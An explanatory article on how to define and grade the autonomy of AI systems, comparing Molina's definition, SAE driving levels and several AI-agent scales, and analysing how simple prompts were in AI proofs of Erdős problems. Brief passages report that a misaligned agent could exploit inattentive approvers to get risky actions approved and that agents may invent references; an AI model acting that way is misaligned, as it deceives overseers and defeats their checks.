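# Autonomy criteria for AI systems: when does a system do a whole task from one simple request?

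## What it means to do a task without human help

An autonomy criterion is a test of how much of a task an AI system does by itself once someone has asked for it. Developers often say that a system works "end to end" when it takes every step from a person's question or command to a result the person can use without further work. Legislators, companies and researchers all use some version of this test, but they differ on how much the system must do by itself.

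Suppose a person makes the same request, "take me to the airport", to a taxi driver, a driverless car and a navigation app. The taxi driver picks a route, drives it, goes round a closed lane and pulls up at the terminal. A driverless car can now do the same. The robotaxi company Waymo opened its rides to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14, 2026, and *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) includes San Antonio International Airport in the service. The navigation app finds a route, perhaps a better one than the taxi driver would have chosen, but the person still has to drive. The taxi driver and the driverless car therefore do the whole task, while the app does only part of it. If the request is "find me the fastest way to the airport", the app does the whole task too.

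### Molina's definition

*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026), a conceptual guide for engineers, gives a definition that fits these verdicts. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to fulfil a request. It is autonomous with respect to a task $T$ if, once asked to perform $T$, it can by itself find and carry out a series of actions, $a_1$ to $a_k$, that achieves what the user asked for, without intervention by the user.

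The user is whoever makes the request, and need not be a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a chatbot that receives a medical question from a human and passes it to a specialist medical agent. The human is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become the chatbot's user if it replies with a clarifying question, because it did not start the exchange. Molina similarly divides a driverless car into an autopilot that plans the route and a controller that steers and brakes on the autopilot's commands. The passenger can ignore how the work is divided, as long as no human does any part of it.

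The request is everything the user supplies at the start. According to Molina, it can include not only the task but also a goal state, such as the destination, and facts about the situation that the agent cannot observe. For example, if a passenger mentions a flight at nine, that fact is part of the request.

Molina judges success by a performance measure $P$ for each class of tasks and treats the system as working correctly when $P \geq P_{suf}$, a level that is good enough but usually below the best possible. For a taxi ride, $P$ might be travel time, perhaps combined with safety. Whoever specifies the system has to choose the threshold, and whether the system counts as autonomous depends on that choice. For example, a car that always arrives but takes three hours for a twenty-minute trip is autonomous only if the threshold allows three hours.

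"Intervention" has to cover any human act that affects the work between the request and the delivered result, whoever performs it. Taken literally, Molina's definition excludes only help from the user. A car that a company employee steered over a radio link would meet it, though hardly anyone would call that ride autonomous.

An autonomous system may also refuse a request. In Molina's example, a passenger tells the car to ignore traffic laws, and the car refuses because this conflicts with goals that its developers built in permanently. This refusal does not seem to reduce the car's autonomy, since the definition concerns what the agent is able to do. But if the car refuses because the road is too difficult, it has reached the limit of its autonomy.

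That limit depends on conditions as well as on the task. Molina counts a vehicle as more autonomous if it can complete a journey both on a clear highway and in a crowded city centre. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the set of places, weather and traffic in which a vehicle should work correctly. Waymo's domain shrank in November 2026, when the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to act (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). ABC News describes the halt as temporary (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Whether the same car can fulfil a passenger's request without a driver could therefore depend on the road.

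People can also widen a system's autonomy by preparing its surroundings. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, observes that robots on an assembly line perform delicate work reliably because people have meticulously prepared everything around them. Castelfranchi (2011), in a set of conference slides, describes autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y, in context C, for a given goal. A claim that omits any of these is incomplete. For example, "This car is autonomous" is shorthand for something like "this car needs no human driver to carry passengers on these streets".

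### The abstraction gap

A thermostat meets Molina's definition. Once someone sets it to 21 °C, it compares the measured temperature with the target and switches the heater on or off without human help. Few people would find this as impressive as a car driving itself across town. Molina's term for the difference is the *abstraction gap*, the distance between the level at which the user words the task and the level at which the agent has to act. The wider the gap, the more of the translation from request to action the user leaves to the agent. "Maintain temperature at 21 °C" translates into action almost immediately, whereas "Take me to the airport" doesn't mention acceleration, braking or steering, so the car has to work those out.

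Whether a system needs help after a request depends on how much the request specifies as well as on what the system can do. Suppose a passenger dictates every turn, the lane to use and the place to stop before the trip, then says nothing more. The car completes the trip without intervention, just as it would have if told "take me to the airport", but the passenger has already done most of the planning. A claim that a system needed no help after the request is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the request left for the system to do.

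Systems built on large language models can take loose requests. Molina's example is "should I take an umbrella for my trip to Madrid tomorrow?" To answer yes or no, the agent has to work out that it needs a forecast for Madrid, consult a weather service, interpret the forecast and turn it into advice. A language model by itself cannot look up tomorrow's weather, so developers combine it with a memory and a set of tools. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call such additions scaffolding. Another common word is *harness*, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, standing instructions and sometimes copies of itself to work with.

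People write the harness before the request arrives, so their work is not an intervention. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and environment. A developer who reports that a model did a task alone is therefore reporting on the model and its harness together.

### Capability, generality and agency

Capability is how well a system performs a task under stated conditions, including any help those conditions allow. Feng and colleagues describe a capable agent that does well on benchmarks but lacks autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. An agent with modest capability can still be autonomous if its developers let it run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

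Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from success more clearly than Molina does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, an agent that runs unsupervised all night and produces useless work is still highly autonomous. Molina's definition requires success, so the same agent has no autonomy with respect to that task.

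The two accounts also seem to disagree about an agent that could finish a task alone but has to ask permission. Molina's definition depends on what the agent can do, which suggests that this agent qualifies. But Molina also grades systems by how much the user intervenes, and on that scale a system that needs confirmation for every action ranks well below the top, much as it would for Feng and colleagues. The conflict mostly disappears if one judges the system as its developers deploy it, including the requirement to ask permission.

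Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do. The chess computer Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, as Molina notes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate several systems on autonomy and generality separately, and the ratings come apart in both directions. Waymo's car scores high on autonomy and lower on generality, since it handles only driving and navigation. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, could translate, give advice and write code, so it scores higher than the car on generality, but they rate its autonomy as only partial. (Whether a generally intelligent system would also have to be autonomous is a further dispute, and definitions of general intelligence differ on it.)

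Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, though many writers use the words interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus for action, and in practice they tie it to the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use a calculator but cannot browse the web has very little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

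Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of agency. What Feng and colleagues call agency is closest to what they call "efficacy", the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. This difference greatly affects risk but need not affect autonomy, because if the user asked only for a recommendation, the program that recommends has done the whole task.

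### Choosing one's own goals

Philosophers generally mean something stronger by autonomy than engineers do. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) explains that engineers mean an agent's ability to pursue a fixed goal independently of human guidance, while philosophers mean the capacity to "give oneself the law" and so decide what one's goal will be. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, provides names for the two. Executive autonomy is independence in carrying out a goal, wherever the goal came from, and motivational autonomy is having goals of one's own.

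A taxi passenger has motivational autonomy without executive autonomy, at least for this trip, because the wish to reach the airport is their own but someone else drives. A driverless car has executive autonomy but doesn't choose its destination.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, base their theory on the motivational sense. They define three nested classes. An object is anything with attributes and possible actions. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, including somebody else's. An unused coffee cup is only an object, but while it holds someone's coffee, it is that person's agent. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are preferences that generate goals. Greed, for example, might generate the goal of robbing a bank. The cup can never be autonomous, because it cannot generate goals. Luck and d'Inverno hold that autonomy "either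 exists or it does not", whatever the context.

An agent can be autonomous in one of the two senses but not in the other. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe argue in *Autonomy* that an agent that generates its own goals remains autonomous even if it depends on others to achieve them. Under Molina's definition, however, an agent that depends on its user's help to carry out a task is not autonomous with respect to that task.

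Still, choosing a goal is harder to separate from carrying one out than the definitions suggest. Luck and d'Inverno illustrate autonomy with a factory robot that fits tyres to cars, stopping to recharge when its power is low and pausing when it might overheat. Molina describes nearly the same robot in a warehouse, and treats the same recharging behaviour as a subgoal that serves the robot's main tasks. An agent that faces a wide abstraction gap usually has to set its own subgoals, so executive autonomy involves some goal-making. The end-to-end criterion leaves only the top-level goal to the user.

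Standards bodies also disagree about what "autonomous" means. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is only "automated". ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), however, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, which is close to Molina's sense. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, notes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others in which the goals come from outside the system. It quotes one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a human operator or another system assigns the goals.

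When Waymo offers a "fully autonomous ride", it means that nobody has to drive. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses the term for the highest of three levels of autonomy, where AI can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight. Confusing the two meanings has practical consequences, because an argument against building such AI is not, by itself, an argument against robotaxis.

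### What the definition leaves open

Even when autonomy is limited to the executive sense, Molina's definition does not specify how much detail a request may contain. A passenger can name the airport or dictate every turn, and the car may need no further help in either case. The definition also does not specify when preparing for a task becomes doing it. If people arrange a factory so thoroughly that a robot only has to repeat one movement, they have arguably done much of the task in advance.

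It is also unclear which human acts after the request count as help. If a passenger asks a self-driving car to go to the airport, taking the wheel clearly counts, but it is less clear whether answering "which terminal?" or pressing a button to approve the route does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that Waymo can monitor its cars remotely and that a car may request human assistance in unusual situations. If a remote worker tells a stopped car which lane is open, and the car does all the driving, it is hard to say whether the passenger reached the airport without human help.

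The last uncertainty is where the task begins and ends. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Go-playing program AlphaGo only an intermediate rating for autonomy, partly because people had to start and end its games. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 lower still, partly because people had to initiate its tasks and verify its output. But starting a game looks much like making the request, which every system needs under Molina's definition. Verifying an answer might be the last step of the task or something the user does with a finished result. The airport trip has the same problem. A taxi driver might lift the bags out of the boot and a driverless car will not, so whether the car has done the whole task depends on whether "take me to the airport" includes unloading the luggage.

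## Scales that grade systems by the human help they need

A system that cannot do a whole task by itself may still do most of it. A car that drives itself except in heavy snow is far more useful to its driver than one that must be steered the whole way, but both fail a yes-or-no test of autonomy. Engineers have therefore graded systems on scales since the 1970s, with a human doing everything at the bottom and a machine doing everything at the top. The scales differ in what changes from one level to the next, and most of all in what the top level requires.

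### Ten levels of automation

The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance to search for objects, handle them and recover them. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter it. Later writers often quote the simpler wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In outline:

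| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
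| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Suppose an operator has to decide where a robot arm should grip an object on the seabed. At level 2 the computer shows the operator every possible grip, at level 3 it shows a handful, and at level 4 it recommends one. The operator still has to move the arm at all three levels. At level 5 the operator only has to approve the recommended grip, and the arm then moves by itself.

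Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator has left the console, a level 5 arm waits indefinitely, while a level 6 arm closes as soon as the time for a veto runs out. From level 7 upwards, the operator gives no help with the decision, and the levels differ mainly in how much the operator finds out about it. A computer that needs no help could therefore be at any of the top four levels.

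The scale also grades one decision at a time. Recovering an object involves many decisions, some of which might be at level 3 and others at level 8.

### Who has to be ready to drive

Driving has the most widely used scale. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and last revised them in 2021, as standard J3016. There are six, numbered from 0:

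| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | Car controls one of the two | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | Car controls both | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | Car | Car | Human, when the car asks | Limited |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Any that a typical human driver could manage |

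A level 1 car might keep its distance from the car in front while the driver steers. At level 2 the car steers too, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct any mistake at once. At level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals for it or obviously breaks down. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If the car fails, or reaches the edge of the conditions its developers built it for, it has to get to safety on its own, for example by pulling over and stopping.

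The step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most to the person in the driver's seat, because a level 3 driver may have nothing to do for an hour but still cannot go to sleep.

People already have nothing to do while a level 4 car drives, so the step to level 5 instead expands the range of conditions the car can drive in, called its operational design domain. A level 4 car has a limited domain, while a level 5 car can drive in any conditions a human driver could manage, so it may still refuse to set off in a white-out snowstorm. The size of a level 4 car's domain doesn't affect its level, so a shuttle that drives slowly along one private road and a robotaxi that serves a whole city can both be level 4. For the same reason, Waymo's robotaxis did not drop a level when the company took them off freeways.

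Under the SAE standard, a car's level also reflects what the manufacturer designed it to do, not how well it performs. A level 4 car is still level 4 even if it keeps stranding its passengers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in general, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, includes their scale. At level 1 a system can do a single automated task, and its principal (the person it works for) directly oversees everything else. At level 2 it can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to be ready to take control at any time. At level 3 it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it can do all tasks without oversight or control.

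Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's adaptation of the SAE levels mixes autonomy with generality, which they also grade on a separate scale. The lower SAE levels divide up one task, driving, whereas the adapted lower levels depend partly on how many tasks the system can do. An agent that does one job perfectly with nobody watching is therefore hard to place, because it does a single automated task, as at level 1, but works without oversight, as at level 5.

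### From tools to agents

Molina's five levels apply to any task. For a trip to the airport, a level 1 system informs the user about traffic, and the user decides what to do. A level 2 system recommends a route, which the user drives. A level 3 system drives, but the user must confirm each action first. A level 4 system drives while the user supervises and intervenes if necessary. At level 5, the user only names the destination. Level 3 would be impractical in a car, which makes many small corrections every minute, but it is reasonable for an agent that sends emails or moves money.

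Molina connects these levels to the common distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop". At levels 1 to 3 the human is in the loop, because the work cannot proceed without them. At level 4 the human is on the loop, watching the work and intervening only when something seems wrong.

A system's level on this scale depends on the task. The navigation app is at level 2 if the user wants to get to the airport, but at level 5 if the user only wants to know the fastest route.

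*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades the relationship between the human and the AI. At level 0 there is no AI, as when someone sketches with a pencil. At level 1 AI is a tool for minor parts of a task that the human fully controls, such as checking grammar. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when a person asks, for example to summarise a set of documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator on equal terms with the human, as when a chess player trains by playing a chess program and analysing the games with it.

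At level 4, AI is an expert that leads the work, while the human gives guidance or does some sub-tasks. The paper's example is using AI for scientific discovery, such as research on protein folding. At level 5, AI is an agent, defined simply as fully autonomous AI. The paper's only example in 2023 was a personal assistant that did not yet exist.

Morris and colleagues do not assume that a higher level is better. Greater capability "unlocks" a higher level, meaning that people could use AI successfully at that level, but designers and users may still choose a lower one. They therefore treat autonomy as separate from general intelligence. Even if cars could drive themselves everywhere, people would still want level 0 for teaching learners, driving tests, fun and weather that blinds the sensors.

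The job titles in this scale are easy to confuse with those of Feng and colleagues, who use some of the same words for the user. At level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant that waits for a person to call on it. Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant at their level 3, where the agent leads and the user waits for questions.

### One request, five user roles

Feng and colleagues define each level by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate all five with a user who asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. It can browse the web, use ordinary programs, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with the user.

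At level 1 the user is an operator and plans the whole project. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and summarises a report at the click of a button. When the user has downloaded datasets and opened a code editor, the agent suggests how to complete lines of code. It may offer help unasked, but it doesn't act on an offer until the user accepts.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and divides up the work. In the example, the user gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. Both work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent finds a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts repeating the same searches or inventing references, the user can take over its part.

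At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent again proposes a plan, but the user can change it only by sending comments. For example, the user might ask the agent to leave out quantitative analysis until they have seen its research questions, and the agent then rewrites the plan. As it works, the agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step but cannot take over. The agent asks for any password it needs that only the user has.

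At level 4 the user is an approver. Before submitting the request, the user can list the actions that will need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It asks for passwords to the databases it tries to use, and otherwise skips articles it cannot open. If an analysis tool requires an access key and the user has none, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it chooses a format, a casual document in bullet points, and asks the user to confirm it. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

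At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans, reads, revises its plan, downloads government data, writes code to analyse it, draws the charts and polishes the report through several drafts. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way round. The user can read a log of its actions but cannot give it input, and the only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

The example supports their view that autonomy is a design decision, but it is less clear that the five roles form a single sequence. Between levels 2 and 3 the user loses the power to take over and to edit the agent's output, and between levels 3 and 4 the agent stops asking for preferences. A developer could easily make one change without the other, for example by building an agent that never asks for preferences but lets the user edit everything it writes.

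Feng and colleagues also think the risks of their own top level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for tasks where the material may be so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse, and for closed environments where the agent's mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

### Disagreement at the top

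Lassiter and Bent present four scales for the autonomy of AI agents. Three come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Morris and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues. The fourth comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and has four levels. At the lowest level, the system can only recommend actions. At the second, it acts if a human approves. At the third, it acts unless a human stops it, and at the highest, it acts entirely on its own.

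All of these scales end with something like full autonomy, but they define it differently. For example, a driverless car might complete every trip in its home city without help, yet have a working steering wheel that the passenger may take at any moment but never needs to.

| Scale | What the top level requires | Where the car belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer ignores the human | 6 to 8 out of 10 |
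| SAE | No human driver needed in any ordinary conditions | 4 out of 5 |
| Molina | The user only specifies the task | 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Fully autonomous AI that knows when to consult humans | Probably 5 out of 5 |
| Feng and colleagues | No user involvement except an off-switch | Unclear: it has features of 2, 4 and 5 |
| OECD | The system acts without human involvement | 3 out of 4 |

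On the scale of Sheridan and Verplank, the car's level depends on when its dashboard informs the passenger. If the car announces each lane change and leaves time for an objection, it is at level 6. If it reports the lane change afterwards, it is at level 7, and if it reports only when the passenger asks, it is at level 8. It cannot be at level 10, because it does not ignore a passenger who takes the wheel. On the SAE scale, the car is at level 4 because it works in only one city, whether or not it has a steering wheel.

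Molina places a system at level 4 if it works under the supervision of a user who may intervene, and at level 5 if it works without any intervention. The car seems to fit level 5 better, even when the passenger watches the road, which matches the description of level 4. Molina defines autonomy by what a system can do by itself, and this car can make the whole trip whether the passenger is watching or asleep.

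The steering wheel matters most in Feng and colleagues' framework, where being able to take control of the agent's work at any point is a feature of level 2. But the car drives far more independently than anything else at that level. Level 4 is closer, since the user gets involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs approval, though neither happens with this car. Level 5 rules out any means of involvement except the off-switch, so the steering wheel excludes the car. However, the car does reach level 5 under the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels, because it succeeds without help in the first round.

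If the manufacturer removed the steering wheel, the car could become level 5 by both standards, although it would drive exactly as before and its level on Molina's scale would stay the same. Molina's scale is probably more useful to a passenger who wants to know whether they can sleep on the way to the airport, while a regulator who wants to know whether anyone can correct the car during the trip would learn more from Feng and colleagues.

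The scales also differ on whether a system can ask the user questions. At the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, a system can act without continuous oversight "but knows when to consult humans". Suppose the report-writing agent notices that "economic impact" could mean growth or jobs, and asks which the user has in mind. This may be what a fully autonomous system should do on Morris and colleagues' scale, but a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale has no way to receive the answer.

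Writers disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent write that none are yet in operation, citing a review from 2025. But in June 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Voyager and The AI Scientist as examples of level 5 systems. Voyager explores the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it. Both statements could be true, because an agent that runs to the end without accepting any input meets the description of level 5 even if it works only inside a game or writes poor papers.

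### Three quantities in one number

Much of this disagreement arises because a single number represents three things: the help a system needs, the help it permits, and the range of conditions it can handle.

Molina's level 5 requires a system to be able to perform a task well enough (reaching the threshold $P_{suf}$) without human help under the given conditions, but places no clear limit on how people can intervene after the request. The level 5 of Feng and colleagues requires that people be able to intervene only through an off-switch. SAE levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions under which the system can perform the task well enough without human help.

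Developers can change these quantities separately. Removing the steering wheel shrinks $A$ but does not change $N$ or $D$. Teaching the car to handle construction zones enlarges $D$ without changing the passenger's controls. A system can even need help that it does not permit. For example, a report-writing agent might fail for lack of a password that its user would happily supply but has no way to enter. This agent is still at level 5 under Feng and colleagues' definition, which does not require success.

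Approvals are a little awkward to count. If an agent has to get permission before spending money, $N$ for the deployed system includes the user's click to approve. The developer could reduce $N$ to zero by removing the requirement, but this would not make the model more capable.

Feng and colleagues give an example of why this matters for safety. One agent earns money by itself, and another needs a simple approval from its user first. The two are about equally risky in practice because the approval takes only one click, but a safety policy based only on what agents achieve alone would treat the first as more dangerous.

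Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents higher as the user provides less input and as developers write less of the code. A more autonomous system need not leave people with less control, although the paper concludes that it does. The passenger in the car with a steering wheel gives up no control on a trip that needs no help, and Morris and colleagues accept that high automation can coexist with high human control.

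But Mitchell and colleagues may be right more often in practice than the example suggests, because permission to intervene is of little use if nobody is watching. A sleeping passenger can't use the steering wheel. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about level 4, where users who have stopped following the work may approve whatever the agent proposes. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

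### Are levels worth having?

Some critics object to the idea of levels itself. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten levels but argued that a system can have a different level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. One medical system might read scans and estimate risks with no help but leave every treatment decision to a doctor. Another might rely on a doctor's diagnosis and then calculate and deliver a drug dose automatically. Averaging the levels of the four functions could give both systems the same score, even though the first can misread a scan and the second can give a patient too much of a drug.

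Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. A driver who moves from an SAE level 2 car to a level 3 car no longer has to watch the road, but must now be ready to take over at short notice after a long time doing nothing. A scale that treats each level as slightly less human work than the last would leave out this new task.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that studies of levels of autonomy were not much use to people designing systems. One of its complaints was that levels suggest a vehicle will work at a single level for an entire mission. A drone might instead fly to its search area unaided, need an operator's judgement to identify what it finds there, and then fly home unaided. The Board's own definition ties autonomy to "a particular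 action of a system", as quoted in Bornstein's Pentagon briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015). The Board recommended that the Department stop debating levels and look at how people and machines divide responsibility across a mission, how that division changes over time, and what designers trade away by choosing it.

This report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) to attack common beliefs about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. According to a University of Colorado summary, the myths include the ideas that autonomy has one dimension and that it has clearly separated levels. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. These correspond roughly to needing little help and allowing little. A machine with much more freedom than ability is likely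 to get into trouble that nobody can get it out of, while one with much more ability than freedom wastes its operator's time.

These objections are strong against using levels to design a system. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, critics complained that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, although the levels were never intended for that in the original paper. Levels can also help people know what to expect. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Telling those users that they are "approvers" would give them a rough idea of their job, though it would not fully describe the agent.

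Organisations are already using levels in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the SAE levels as evidence that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice.

But the SAE levels are a favourable case, because they cover one task, and engineers, regulators and drivers share an interest in knowing who has to be ready to drive. AI agents do many tasks, and nobody has settled which feature of their autonomy matters most. A "level 4 agent" could be one that works alone in certain circumstances (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel), leads while a human guides it (Morris and colleagues), stops for approval (Feng and colleagues) or acts with no human involvement (the OECD, whose highest level is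 4).

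## What counts as a simple question or command

"Take me to the airport" is five words long, leaves the route to the driver, and is a request anyone can make. These three properties occur together here, so a passenger has no reason to distinguish them, but many other requests have some of them without the others.

### Three kinds of simplicity

A request can be simple because it is *short*, *hands-off* (it gives little information about how to do the task), or *easy to write* (the user needs no expertise).

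A request can be short, easy to write, or hands-off, meaning that it leaves the work to the system, and these properties don't always occur together. A tenant who pastes a forty-page lease into a chatbot and asks "can my landlord keep the deposit?" has sent a very long request, but it was easy to write and leaves all the legal work to the chatbot. "Prove that every finite bridgeless loopless multigraph has a cycle double cover" is short and hands-off, but only someone who knows graph theory could write it. The eight-word request "Try a Markov chain with von Mangoldt weights" is not hands-off, because it would have given the system the main idea behind one of the best-known AI proofs of 2026.

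Whether a request is hands-off matters most for an autonomy criterion, because it determines how much of the work the user leaves to the system. This is close to what Molina calls the abstraction gap. The request's length mainly affects convenience, and how easy it is to write affects who can use the system.

### Liam Price's prompt

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro an open question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he got a proof with a single prompt.

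The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as $\{6, 10, 15\}$. Erdős gave each primitive set $A$ a score:

$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}$$

In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in $A$ is at least $x$, the highest possible score falls towards 1 as $x$ grows. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives the previous best proven bound as about 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro proved that $f(A) \leq 1 + O(1/\log x)$, so any excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of $1/\log x$.

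Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price entered the problem statement "without other information". This is nearly right, but the shared chat, which a commenter copied into pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, has 50 words around the statement. Price used four of them to forbid searching the internet, 25 to describe the task as a test of how well the model can craft creative proofs, 10 to ask for a "full unconditional proof or disproof", and the last 11 to remind the model that the argument may need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The model then worked for 80 minutes.

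Price's prompt gave no method of proof. The reminder about novelty might count as a faint hint, since the experts who had tried the problem all began with the same standard moves, but it would apply equally to almost any problem that has been open for sixty years. Price also did not say which answer was correct. The commenter who tried the same prompt on ChatGPT's free plan made no progress, as one would expect if the solution came from the model and not from the prompt.

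The request was easy for Price to send, but that doesn't mean it was easy to write. Price did not know the problem's history and did not need to, because three mathematicians had formulated the question and Bloom had put it on the website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Bloom's work as crucial, since Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version.

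The 50 words also reflect some expertise, though in handling chatbots rather than in mathematics. Price and a friend, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, had noticed that an earlier model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved. They learned to phrase requests so that the problem seemed easier than it was, which Barreto calls "gaslighting". Keeping the model off the internet has a similar effect, because it cannot look up whether anyone has solved the problem.

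It is unclear how much the wording mattered. In the comments on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, a mathematician describes ten more runs that the firm Arb Research did with the same model. Eight of the runs produced a claimed proof, so the first success was probably not a fluke. But Arb Research also asked the model not to search the internet, so its runs cannot show whether that instruction was necessary.

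### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI's most famous prompt of the summer looks very different. In July 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about fifty years. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, a cycle is a loop of edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* shows that every finite graph without bridges has a collection of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces cover each edge exactly twice.

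The user's side of the work was one message, which the company published as OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. It has 693 words, not counting its heading:

| Part of the prompt | Words | Would a strict criterion allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem | 131 | Yes |
| Standard for a finished answer | 87 | Yes |
| Which way the answer goes | 12 | No |
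| Advice on method, including how to run the agents | 333 | No |
| Encouragement to keep going | 83 | No |
| Rules for searching the web | 47 | In part |

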